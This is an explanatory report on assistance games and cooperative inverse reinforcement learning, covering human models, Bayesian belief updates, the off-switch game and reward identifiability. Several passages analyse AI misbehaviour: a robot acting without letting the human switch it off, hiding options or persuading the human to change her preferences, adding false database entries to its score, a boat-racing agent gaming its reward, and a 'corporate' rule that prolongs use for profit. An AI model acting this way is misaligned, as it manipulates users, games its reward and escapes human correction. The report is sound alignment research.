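# What makes a robot's payoff the human's own: the pointer problem and the identifiability problem

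## Assistance games and the idea of a shared payoff

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing, at the start, what the person wants. It has two players, conventionally called the human and the robot (shorthand for any AI system, with or without a body), who share one reward function. Only the human knows the function at the start, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does while already trying to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and presented it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want when people are bad at writing that down. Many papers still use that title, or the abbreviation CIRL, as the model's name.

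### States, actions and rewards

The model builds on the Markov decision process, the usual way in AI of describing a series of choices. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a small kitchen. A *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, here how many portions of bread, meat and tomatoes are ready. An *action* is what a player can do in one step, here prepare one portion of an ingredient or do nothing. A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action, say 1 for completing the right meal and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

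The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a meal ready now is worth 1, a meal one step away 0.9, and a meal two steps away 0.81. The action-value, written Q, is the total reward a player can expect from taking a particular action now and choosing well afterwards.

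Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. In the version relevant here, the robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises those probabilities as it watches. The reward parameter, θ, labels the candidates. If a cook is making either a plain meat sandwich or soup, θ has two possible values, "sandwich" and "soup". When the cook reaches for tomatoes, the robot raises the probability of "soup", because a plain meat sandwich doesn't need them.

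### Boltzmann rationality

To infer θ from an action, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward function behaves. The earliest methods assumed that people always take the best action, so a single mistake can permanently mislead the robot. If a person who prefers soup absent-mindedly cuts a second slice of bread when the soup needs only one, the robot has to rule out soup for good.

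The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability, but not always:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}$$

The sum runs over all available actions, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the best one. Suppose someone values coffee at 2 and tea at 1. With β = 1 they choose coffee with probability e²/(e² + e¹), about 73%. With β = 0 they choose at random, and with β = 5 they choose coffee more than 99% of the time.

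β describes the person, but it also determines how much the robot learns from each of their actions. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be this coffee-lover or a tea-lover with the two values swapped. If β is 1, seeing the person choose coffee once raises the probability that they are the coffee-lover to 73%, and seeing it again raises it to 88%. If β is 5, one choice makes the robot almost certain. If β is 0, the robot learns nothing, however many times the person chooses coffee.

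*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for the formula. It starts from a person who settles for good enough, with an average reward that falls short of the best by some margin. If the modeller assumes nothing else about how this person chooses, the result is the Boltzmann distribution, and β falls as the margin grows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models are just as intuitive, such as random-utility models, in which people always pick the option that looks best but their valuations fluctuate. It argues that inferring human values accurately will take richer models of limited rationality. Even so, *Human irrationality* (2021) describes the Boltzmann formula as the most popular model of noisy choice in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard in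 reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in which people compare a model's outputs and a network learns to predict their judgements. In that method, β is normally one fixed number that stands for all the noise in the comparisons.

### Serving a reward without adopting it

Inverse reinforcement learning suggests an obvious plan for alignment. In *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later*, Lawrence Chan recalls the naive form it took in the mid-2010s, which was to infer the reward function that explains a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise that function. People already knew this had problems, and the 2016 paper started from two of them.

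A robot can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a person's behaviour that the person wants coffee. If it then adopts the learned reward function as its own, the robot will want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore gave the robot a fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and left it uncertain about what that reward is. Learning about the reward makes the robot better at meeting this objective without changing it.

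The second problem took more work to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the human as efficiently pursuing their own goals while a machine watches, so it leaves out teaching by the human and questions or practice by the robot. But making a quick cup of coffee is a poor way to teach anyone to make coffee. A person who wanted help tomorrow would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare beans are. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under supervision, even if the coffee turned out badly.

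Half of the solution already existed in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which defined the hidden-goal Markov decision process. In this model, an assistant sees the state of the world and everything a person does, but never the person's goal. The two share one objective, and all rewards are counted from the person's side. Fern and colleagues tested the model on people playing two simple computer games and on guessing which folder a computer user was looking for, and it saved the users a good deal of effort. But the model assumes that the person follows a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, which turns their goal and the current state into actions. The assistant plans around that policy, and the person never changes what they do to make their goal clearer. The 2016 paper dropped the fixed policy and made the human a second player.

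### The game and one round of play

Formally, an assistance game is a tuple, which is just an ordered list of ingredients:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | counts of bread, meat and tomatoes |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | prepare one portion of something, or nothing |
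| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | each portion adds one to its count |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters | sandwich, soup |
| R | the one reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 when the meal that θ stands for is ready, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the starting probabilities for the state and θ | an empty counter, even odds on the two meals |
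| γ | the discount factor | say, 0.9 |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both observe the current state and choose an action. Each then sees what the other did, the world moves to its next state, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). In some versions the players take turns. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), for example, the human moves first and the robot responds.

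This set-up assumes that the human knows θ completely from the first moment. Chan calls this a very weird thing to assume about people, who often find out what they like by trying it. The robot, meanwhile, never sees its rewards, because its policy takes only past states and actions as input. It "receives" a payoff only in the sense that the payoff defines which of its policies is best. A later paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), lets the assistant observe the reward at the end of each round. This makes the assistant's job quite different, since it can then learn by trial and error which actions earn high rewards.

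In the kitchen example, a sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, and the soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The human cannot tell the robot which meal was ordered. In the first round, the robot prepares bread, which both meals need. If the human prepares tomatoes, the robot can tell that the order is soup, and they finish it in the second round with one more portion of tomatoes and one of meat.

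The human's choice of bread is harder to interpret. A human who ignored the robot could start a sandwich with bread or meat, and a soup with any of the three ingredients. If each option is equally likely, the human starts with bread half the time for a sandwich and a third of the time for a soup, so seeing bread raises the robot's confidence in a sandwich from 50% to only 60%.

### What the robot has to remember

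The robot's *belief* is its current probability for each value of θ. After every human action it updates that belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted this way:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$$

Here πᴴ is the human's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can forget the rest of the history.

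The proof replaces the two players with a single coordinator, who sees only what both players can see and so does not see θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a conditional instruction, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". Any pair of policies corresponds to a plan for the coordinator that earns the same reward. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an ordinary decision problem with part of the state hidden. According to a much older theorem, the best choice in a POMDP depends on the past only through the probabilities it gives to the hidden part of the state. In an assistance game only θ is hidden, because the human has no other private information.

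The result depends on that last fact. When two players each make private observations, each has to reason about what the other has seen and what the other believes about them, and the computation needed for an exact solution becomes doubly exponential in the worst case. This regress doesn't arise when the only private information is a single secret fixed at the start.

The single-agent problem is still hard. The coordinator has to choose among all possible conditional instructions. With four actions and two meals, there are 4² × 4 = 64 options per step, and with ten meals there are more than four million. Malik and colleagues reduced this to the robot's own four actions by working out the human's best reply to each robot plan directly. Their method also allows a Boltzmann-rational human, whereas the original solution was optimal only for a perfectly rational one. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues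 (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used neural networks and search on a much larger problem, a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated human who placed or broke about 200 blocks when working alone needed about 158 with their assistant and finished more of the house. The assistant also saved real players effort.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm for their repeated version of the game can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would earn, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not. Chan thinks this kind of difficulty is a large part of why the approach never caught on for large models.

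### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach, even though the tuple doesn't mention teaching. The human's score depends on what the robot does next, which depends on the robot's belief about θ, which the human's actions can shift. So an action can be worth taking for what it reveals about θ. The robot scores well only by doing what θ rewards, so it has a reason to seek information about θ without an added bonus for curiosity.

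In the kitchen example, the human can teach the robot without reducing the payoff. The human always starts with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, and the robot interprets those actions accordingly. Seeing bread now makes the robot certain that the human wants a sandwich, where before it was only 60% confident, and either meal is ready in two rounds. A human who wanted soup but started with meat might leave the robot leaning towards a sandwich and need a third round, which at γ = 0.9 would reduce both players' payoff from 0.9 to 0.81.

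Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot that assumes the human is working alone cannot get past 60% on that evidence, however rational it assumes the human to be. In their own example, the two players build one of two block shapes. If such a robot starts with less than a one-third belief in the right shape, it will build the wrong one whatever the human does. A robot that reads the human's moves as deliberate signals avoids this problem.

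It can also be worthwhile for the human to give up some reward to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this with a toy problem about making paperclips and staples, then tested it on a grid where a simulated human steers for a while before the robot acts alone. A demonstrator who only seeks reward walks to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who teaches also visits the other good area. They measured the robot's regret, which is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy followed, both judged by the true reward. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports that, over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, teaching cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward had three components and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. However, these lessons came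 from an algorithm that was given knowledge of how the robot would interpret them. Real people may not teach this way, and a robot that expects lessons can misread someone who isn't giving any.

### Whose payoff is it?

All of these results rest on the assumption, stated near the start of the 2016 paper, that "the robot's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward". This is true by definition within the game, which has a single reward function R whose value both players receive. An engineer building the robot has no such function to install. She can specify candidate rewards, a prior over them and a model of the human, and choose a training procedure, which together determine what the machine does. This leaves open what would have to be true of those choices, and of the resulting machine, for its payoff to be the human's own.

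## What "the same payoff" means

When people say that the robot in an assistance game has the same payoff as the human, they may mean one of three things. They may mean that whoever analyses the game scores both players by one function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). They may mean that the robot estimates the human's reward from its belief about θ and picks the action with the highest estimate. Or they may mean that a physical machine, running real software, uses that estimate to choose its actions.

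Only the claim about scoring is true by definition, and it implies very little about the robot. A kitchen robot that ignores the cook and makes soup every day still has R as its payoff, but it scores lower than it could.

### The robot's estimate

For a robot with one action left to take, the claim about the estimate comes down to two lines:

$$a^R = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[R(s,a;\theta)\big] = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta)$$

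$$b(\theta) \propto P_0(\theta)\;\hat{\pi}^H(a^H \mid s;\theta)$$

In the upper line, the robot computes an action's payoff under each possible θ, weights each payoff by its belief in that θ, and adds them up. The lower line is Bayes' rule again, starting from the prior P₀. The hat marks the model of the human, which may differ from πᴴ, the policy the human actually follows. In the solved game the two match, because the solution gives the robot the correct πᴴ.

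The true θ doesn't appear in either line. It can affect the robot only through the human's actions, which the robot interprets using its model of the human. The model also has to cover the actions the human didn't take, which is why Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that the update depends on the entire human policy. For example, choosing tomatoes is evidence that the human wants soup only because someone who wanted a sandwich would have chosen something else.

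### Paperclips and staples

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much depends on the human model. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends. The robot starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of θ as equally likely.

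Suppose the true value of θ is 1/6, so that a staple is worth 5/6 and a paperclip 1/6, and the human makes two staples. The robot will get no more evidence, and the reward is linear in θ, so the expected reward of any action is its reward at the robot's mean estimate of θ. The robot should therefore make 90 staples if that mean is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

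Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. A robot that assumes this and sees the human make two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 to the human.

This report adds the other two rows of the table for comparison. In one, the robot has the human's habits backwards, so it takes two staples as a sign that θ is above 2/3. In the other, it assumes that the human's choice has nothing to do with θ, so its belief doesn't change. The rewards include only the robot's output, since the human's two staples add the same 5/3 in every row.

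| What the robot infers from two staples | Mean θ | What the robot makes | Reward it expects | Reward the human gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ is below 1/3 | 1/6 | 90 staples | 75 | 75 |
| θ is above 2/3 | 5/6 | 90 paperclips | 75 | 15 |
| nothing | 1/2 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |

The game, the data and the "shared" reward are the same in all three rows. The robot that makes 90 paperclips and the one that makes 90 staples both maximise their estimate of the human's reward, and both expect 75. The paperclip robot never sees the reward, so it doesn't find out that the actual payoff is 15. Watching the human make staples every day for a year wouldn't help, because every staple fits its assumption.

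An engineer could build a robot with a backwards model by accident. A person might well make by hand the few items she expects the robot to leave out, and a robot that missed this would infer the opposite of what she wants. The engineer can't count on the data to expose the mistake, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out such reversals.

Assuming too little about the human is safer here, though it wastes evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in their grid experiment, using a parameter that serves the same purpose as β. At zero, the robot learned nothing from the demonstration. At very high values, it expected a nearly perfect path, and since many reward functions share the same best path, the human could not show the robot which one was hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values.

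### Agreeing on what an action means

The backwards model is wrong about this human, but it could be right about another. A human who knew how the robot would interpret her choice should make two paperclips. She would earn only 1/3 from them, compared with 5/3 from two staples, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 75 to her, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 15. Two players who both use this backwards code do almost as well as two who use the ordinary one. Problems arise when the players use different codes, which can happen even if they share a reward.

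Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave it to future work. Their optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, but two independent players would still need a way to arrive at that pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues address this problem in a repeated game where the human's preference can change from round to round. In their solution, the human works out a plan for both players and changes it rarely, so the assistant has time to adapt by trial and error. The paperclip robot couldn't adapt this way because, unlike their assistant, it never sees the reward.

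A robot can also misjudge whether the human is taking it into account. Take a human with θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so if she ignores the robot she makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each herself, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

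Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to expect lessons from a human who isn't teaching or to miss the lessons of one who is. They call a human *literal* if she simply pursues her goal, and a robot literal if it assumes she is doing that. A *pedagogic* human acts to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is pedagogic.

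In their illustration, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is fine, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, lowers its belief that the grass is fine to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the human is teaching, lowers it to zero. If the human was just walking to work, the pedagogic robot is now certain, without good evidence, that walking on the grass is not allowed.

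Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of overconfidence is the worse mistake in every game with a common payoff. Write U for the payoff that both players receive, with the human's type as the first subscript and the robot's as the second, P for pedagogic and L for literal:

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human. The middle one holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The right-hand one holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. All four pairs share the payoff U and differ only in how the human behaves and how the robot thinks she behaves.

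They also tested the robots on grid-world demonstrations from sixty people, some of whom were told that a learner would study what they did. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. But it did no better than the literal robot with people who were teaching, because they didn't quite fit its model of teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still defend the pedagogic robot. They argue that, whether or not its model is accurate, it responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome.

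### Employers and employees

Economists have a much older model of one party acting for another, the principal–agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) summarises it as a principal delegating authority to an agent whose actions may not serve her interests. The two have separate payoffs from the start. For example, an employer wants profit, while an employee wants to earn wages and avoid unnecessary effort, so the employer writes a contract that makes it in the employee's interest to do what the employer wants.

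Sometimes a contract can align the two completely. If the agent doesn't mind risk and has enough money, he can buy the project from the principal for a lump sum and keep everything it earns. He will then run it as an owner would. Usually, though, the principal has to give up some of her gain to motivate the agent.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with the position of someone designing an AI system. Human agents "come with their own utility functions", whereas an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, because the designer sets it. But the system works towards the reward function the designer wrote down, which may not be what she wanted. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. When the stated reward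 and the real goal differ like this, there are two payoffs again, and the system can do well by one at the expense of the other.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, for the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Nobody can foresee every situation, thinking through and writing down the foreseeable ones takes a lot of time and effort, and some things can't be stated in terms that a court can verify or an algorithm can learn.

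The designer of an assistance game leaves θ open, but she can still leave gaps in the candidates, the prior and the human model for the same reasons. The robot that made 90 paperclips had a good set of candidates and a reasonable prior, but its designer got the human model wrong.

The original assistance-game paper attributes misalignment in AI entirely to missing information. On its account, people could program the correct reward function into the machine if they could characterise it. This assumes that the machine will choose actions according to the reward function its designers have in mind. That assumption is a claim about the physical system and needs its own support, especially when the designers train a neural network instead of writing the decision rule themselves.

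### Where the robot's belief comes from

The best-known use of assistance games is to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering some action a but doesn't know its value to the human, Uₐ. The robot can take the action, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

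Suppose the robot thinks that Uₐ is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the human always decides correctly, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. If she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should go ahead without her if e is above 0.4. A robot certain of Uₐ would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose if the human makes mistakes.

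The robot's goal here is the human's utility "by design", but the robot and the human can still end up in conflict. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, made this explicit by representing a fallible human as a rational one who, with some probability, has the opposite utility function. In that case the human and the robot play a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss. Wängberg and colleagues treat the off-switch game as non-cooperative because the robot and the human can have different ideas about what is good for the human.

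Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the robot in this version never learns what the human prefers. They start from three principles that Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original paper, set out for assistance games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In Wängberg and colleagues' version, the robot's beliefs are a few fixed numbers, so human behaviour cannot change them.

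The objection also applies, though less directly, to the original off-switch game. There the robot's belief about Uₐ equals the prior, and its only evidence is the human's decision about the switch, which arrives after the robot has chosen whether to ask for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they also consider a variant in which a customer first gives the robot a noisy estimate of Uₐ. In the full assistance game, the robot learns at every step.

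Benavoli and colleagues rebuild the game as a signalling game, so that the robot learns before it acts. In a signalling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other sees the message and acts. Here the message is a set of the human's choices. In their example, the human wants a good risotto, and for each of eight pairs of butter amounts she tells the robot which she prefers. From these choices the robot computes probabilities for her whole utility function. It then makes a new recipe, sticks to the usual one, or defers to her. If it defers, she picks the recipe that seems better to her at that moment, though she may be mistaken.

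The main results of the original still hold. If the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal, even when the robot is certain of the wrong thing. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on how large the mistakes and the uncertainty are. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred.

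So in the signalling version, the robot works out its belief from evidence instead of getting it from the modeller. It still needs a model of the human. Both players are assumed to know the prior and how noisy the human's choices are, which Benavoli and colleagues admit is unlikely in real applications. They also define the robot's payoff as the human's utility.

A later paper by the same three authors shows how easily a robot can end up with a payoff other than the human's. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) compare several rules the robot could use to choose what to propose. Under the rule they call "corporate", it proposes whatever the human is most likely to accept. Even a robot that knew a rational human's tastes perfectly could then propose any recipe better than her usual one, and would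 not have to offer the best. They point out that this leads to more rounds of messages, which benefits a company that charges by use.

### Four conditions

Four things have to be true for a robot's payoff to actually be the human's own. One is that the robot infers the right reward, or one close enough to act well on. In the paperclip example, the robot doesn't need the exact value of θ, because it makes staples whenever its mean estimate of θ is below 4/9.

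The reward also has to refer to the right things. In the example, it counts the paperclips and staples that the human owns. A real robot would have to rely on a camera image or a stock database, and if its reward counted database entries, it could score well by adding false ones.

The robot must also have nothing to gain by manipulating the evidence of what the human wants or by changing what she wants. Suppose it can make 90 staples but only 60 paperclips, and the human loves paperclips. If the robot inferred her preferences from her choices without considering which options she had, it could hide the paperclip wire, watch her make staples and raise its estimate of what 90 staples are worth. If its score depended on whatever she wanted at the end, it could talk her into preferring staples. The game rules out this kind of persuasion by fixing her preferences, θ, at the start, but people's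 preferences do change.

These three conditions connect the robot's estimate to what the human really wants. The remaining condition is that the robot uses that estimate to choose its actions. An engineer who writes the calculation into the robot's code can check this by reading the code. If she trains a neural network to choose the actions instead, its good behaviour during training doesn't show that it uses the estimate.

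## What behaviour leaves open even when the human is rational

Suppose a person always takes the best action for her reward function, and a robot knows this and can watch her indefinitely. The robot will eventually learn her policy, but it may not learn her reward function, because many reward functions can have the same best policy. Not knowing how rational she is would make this harder.

A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every other candidate. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, express this with two functions. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward R would produce if the robot could watch forever, and let g(R) be whatever the robot wants to work out from R, such as the best way to help. The data identify the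 reward exactly if no two rewards have the same f(R). A helper can manage with less:

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The same help must be best under any two rewards that the data can't distinguish. The paperclip game meets this condition when the human makes two staples, because making 90 more is best under every θ that fits her choice.

### Scale and constants

Multiplying a person's reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of her choices, as Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the multiplier is α, the constant is c and the discount factor is γ, a plan that was worth G is now worth αG + c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of plans stays the same. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and dividing by 3 gives the equivalent rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a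 constant is certain to preserve her choices only if rewards continue for the same length of time whatever she does. In a task that ends when she finishes it, a bonus of 1 per step would give her a reason to take longer.

The scale can matter to a robot that is still unsure what she wants. Suppose the kitchen robot is 60% confident that she wants a sandwich and 40% confident that she wants soup. If each meal is worth 1 to someone who wants it, making the sandwich has an expected reward of 0.6 and making soup 0.4. If soup is instead worth 10 to someone who wants it, making soup has an expected reward of 4, so the robot should make soup. A rational person who wants soup acts the same way in both cases, so the designer has to choose the scale. Noisy choices don't determine the scale either, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves every Boltzmann probability unchanged. In *Efficient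 Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) fix the noise level and measure rewards in the resulting units.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

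$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, a woman works at home, either in her study or in the kitchen, and she prefers the kitchen. Each hour she starts in the kitchen is worth 1 to her, and γ is 0.9. We give the kitchen a potential of 10 and the study 0.

| What she does | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| stays in the study | 0 | 0 |
| walks from the study to the kitchen | 0 | 9 |
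| stays in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| walks from the kitchen to the study | 1 | −9 |

The shaped reward seems to describe someone else, who loves arriving in the kitchen, hates leaving it and gets nothing from being there. But both rewards have the same best policy, which is to go to the kitchen and stay. To see why, add up the shaping terms along any plan:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

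Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the value of every plan from that state by the same amount. If she starts in the kitchen, staying there forever is worth 10, and going to the study for an hour and coming back is worth 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. Under the shaped reward, both values drop by 10, to 0 and −0.9, so staying is still better by 0.9.

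### When the house changes

Suppose the kitchen door starts to stick, so that half of her attempts to get in fail. The robot's expectations should depend on what it thinks the 9 was for. If the 9 is for arriving, a failed attempt earns nothing, the shaping terms still cancel, and the best policy is still to stay in the kitchen. Potential shaping in this form leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

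But the robot may have recorded the 9 as a reward for setting off. It couldn't have discovered this mistake in the old house, because every attempt there succeeded. Under this reading, leaving the kitchen loses her 9, but her attempts to get back in are worth 14.7 on average, a net gain of 5.7. The robot would conclude that she'd like someone to show her out of the kitchen so that she can keep trying the door. In fact, leaving would lower her payoff by about 1.6.

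Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for a change to the reward function that keeps the average reward of each action the same. Such a change can move reward between an action's possible results, and it can assign any reward to results that never happen.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit the behaviour of a person in one fixed environment who chooses with Boltzmann noise and takes that noise into account when planning. The observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit her behaviour. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but her choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free. Van der Laan and colleagues describe the same set of rewards as the true reward plus a potential-shaping term averaged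 over the next state. Even more rewards fit a person who never errs, because her behaviour doesn't show how much worse the rejected actions are.

One reward that always fits the noisy person is the logarithm of the probability with which she takes each action. It scores her most frequent actions highest, so it is a record of her habits. Still, van der Laan and colleagues prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. A robot that took over her tasks in an unchanged house could therefore use it to choose well.

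But an assistant usually changes the house by opening doors, fetching things and making some of her old routines unnecessary. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that rewards that fit equally well can predict different behaviour once the dynamics change. They cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. When the robot lost the use of two legs after training, a policy trained to imitate an expert failed completely, but a learned reward that kept the shaping term separate let the robot find a new way to crawl. That method's guarantee holds only for deterministic environments and rewards that depend on the state alone.

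### Watching in more than one environment

Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* is the choice of units. Two rewards that differ only in scale and a constant lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. Amin and Singh also include in this kind the reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action optimal and so fits anything a rational person does. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the observer has seen. The robot's mistake about the door is of this second kind, and watching her with the sticking door would expose it.

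Their example is a maze in which someone always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and she passes through it when it is on the way. Moving the walls can settle which is true. If she goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y is worth something to her, and the distances show roughly how much.

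An observer who can design any environment can recover any reward that depends only on the state, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The observer first builds environments that give the person direct choices between pairs of states, and each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way, then offers her a choice between each remaining state and a lottery over the best and worst ones, adjusting the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent between a state and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best state, that state's reward is 0.7. With 1,000 states, about ten environments are enough to find the best state, ten more to find the worst, and seven to measure all the others to within 0.01.

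Observing the human in different environments removes only experimental unidentifiability, because each environment rules out the rewards that would have led to different behaviour there. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment still can't be told apart, but if the rewards depend only on the state, they differ only in their units.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also tested an observer who could only move walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of the standard methods they tried was off by more than 5 on the value of at least one square when it used only a single maze.

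A perfectly rational person's choices show only which option is best, but how often a noisy person takes the second-best option also shows how much worse it is for her. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the noise level can recover the reward up to a constant from her choices in two environments whose dynamics or discount factors differ enough, such as the house before and after the door started to stick.

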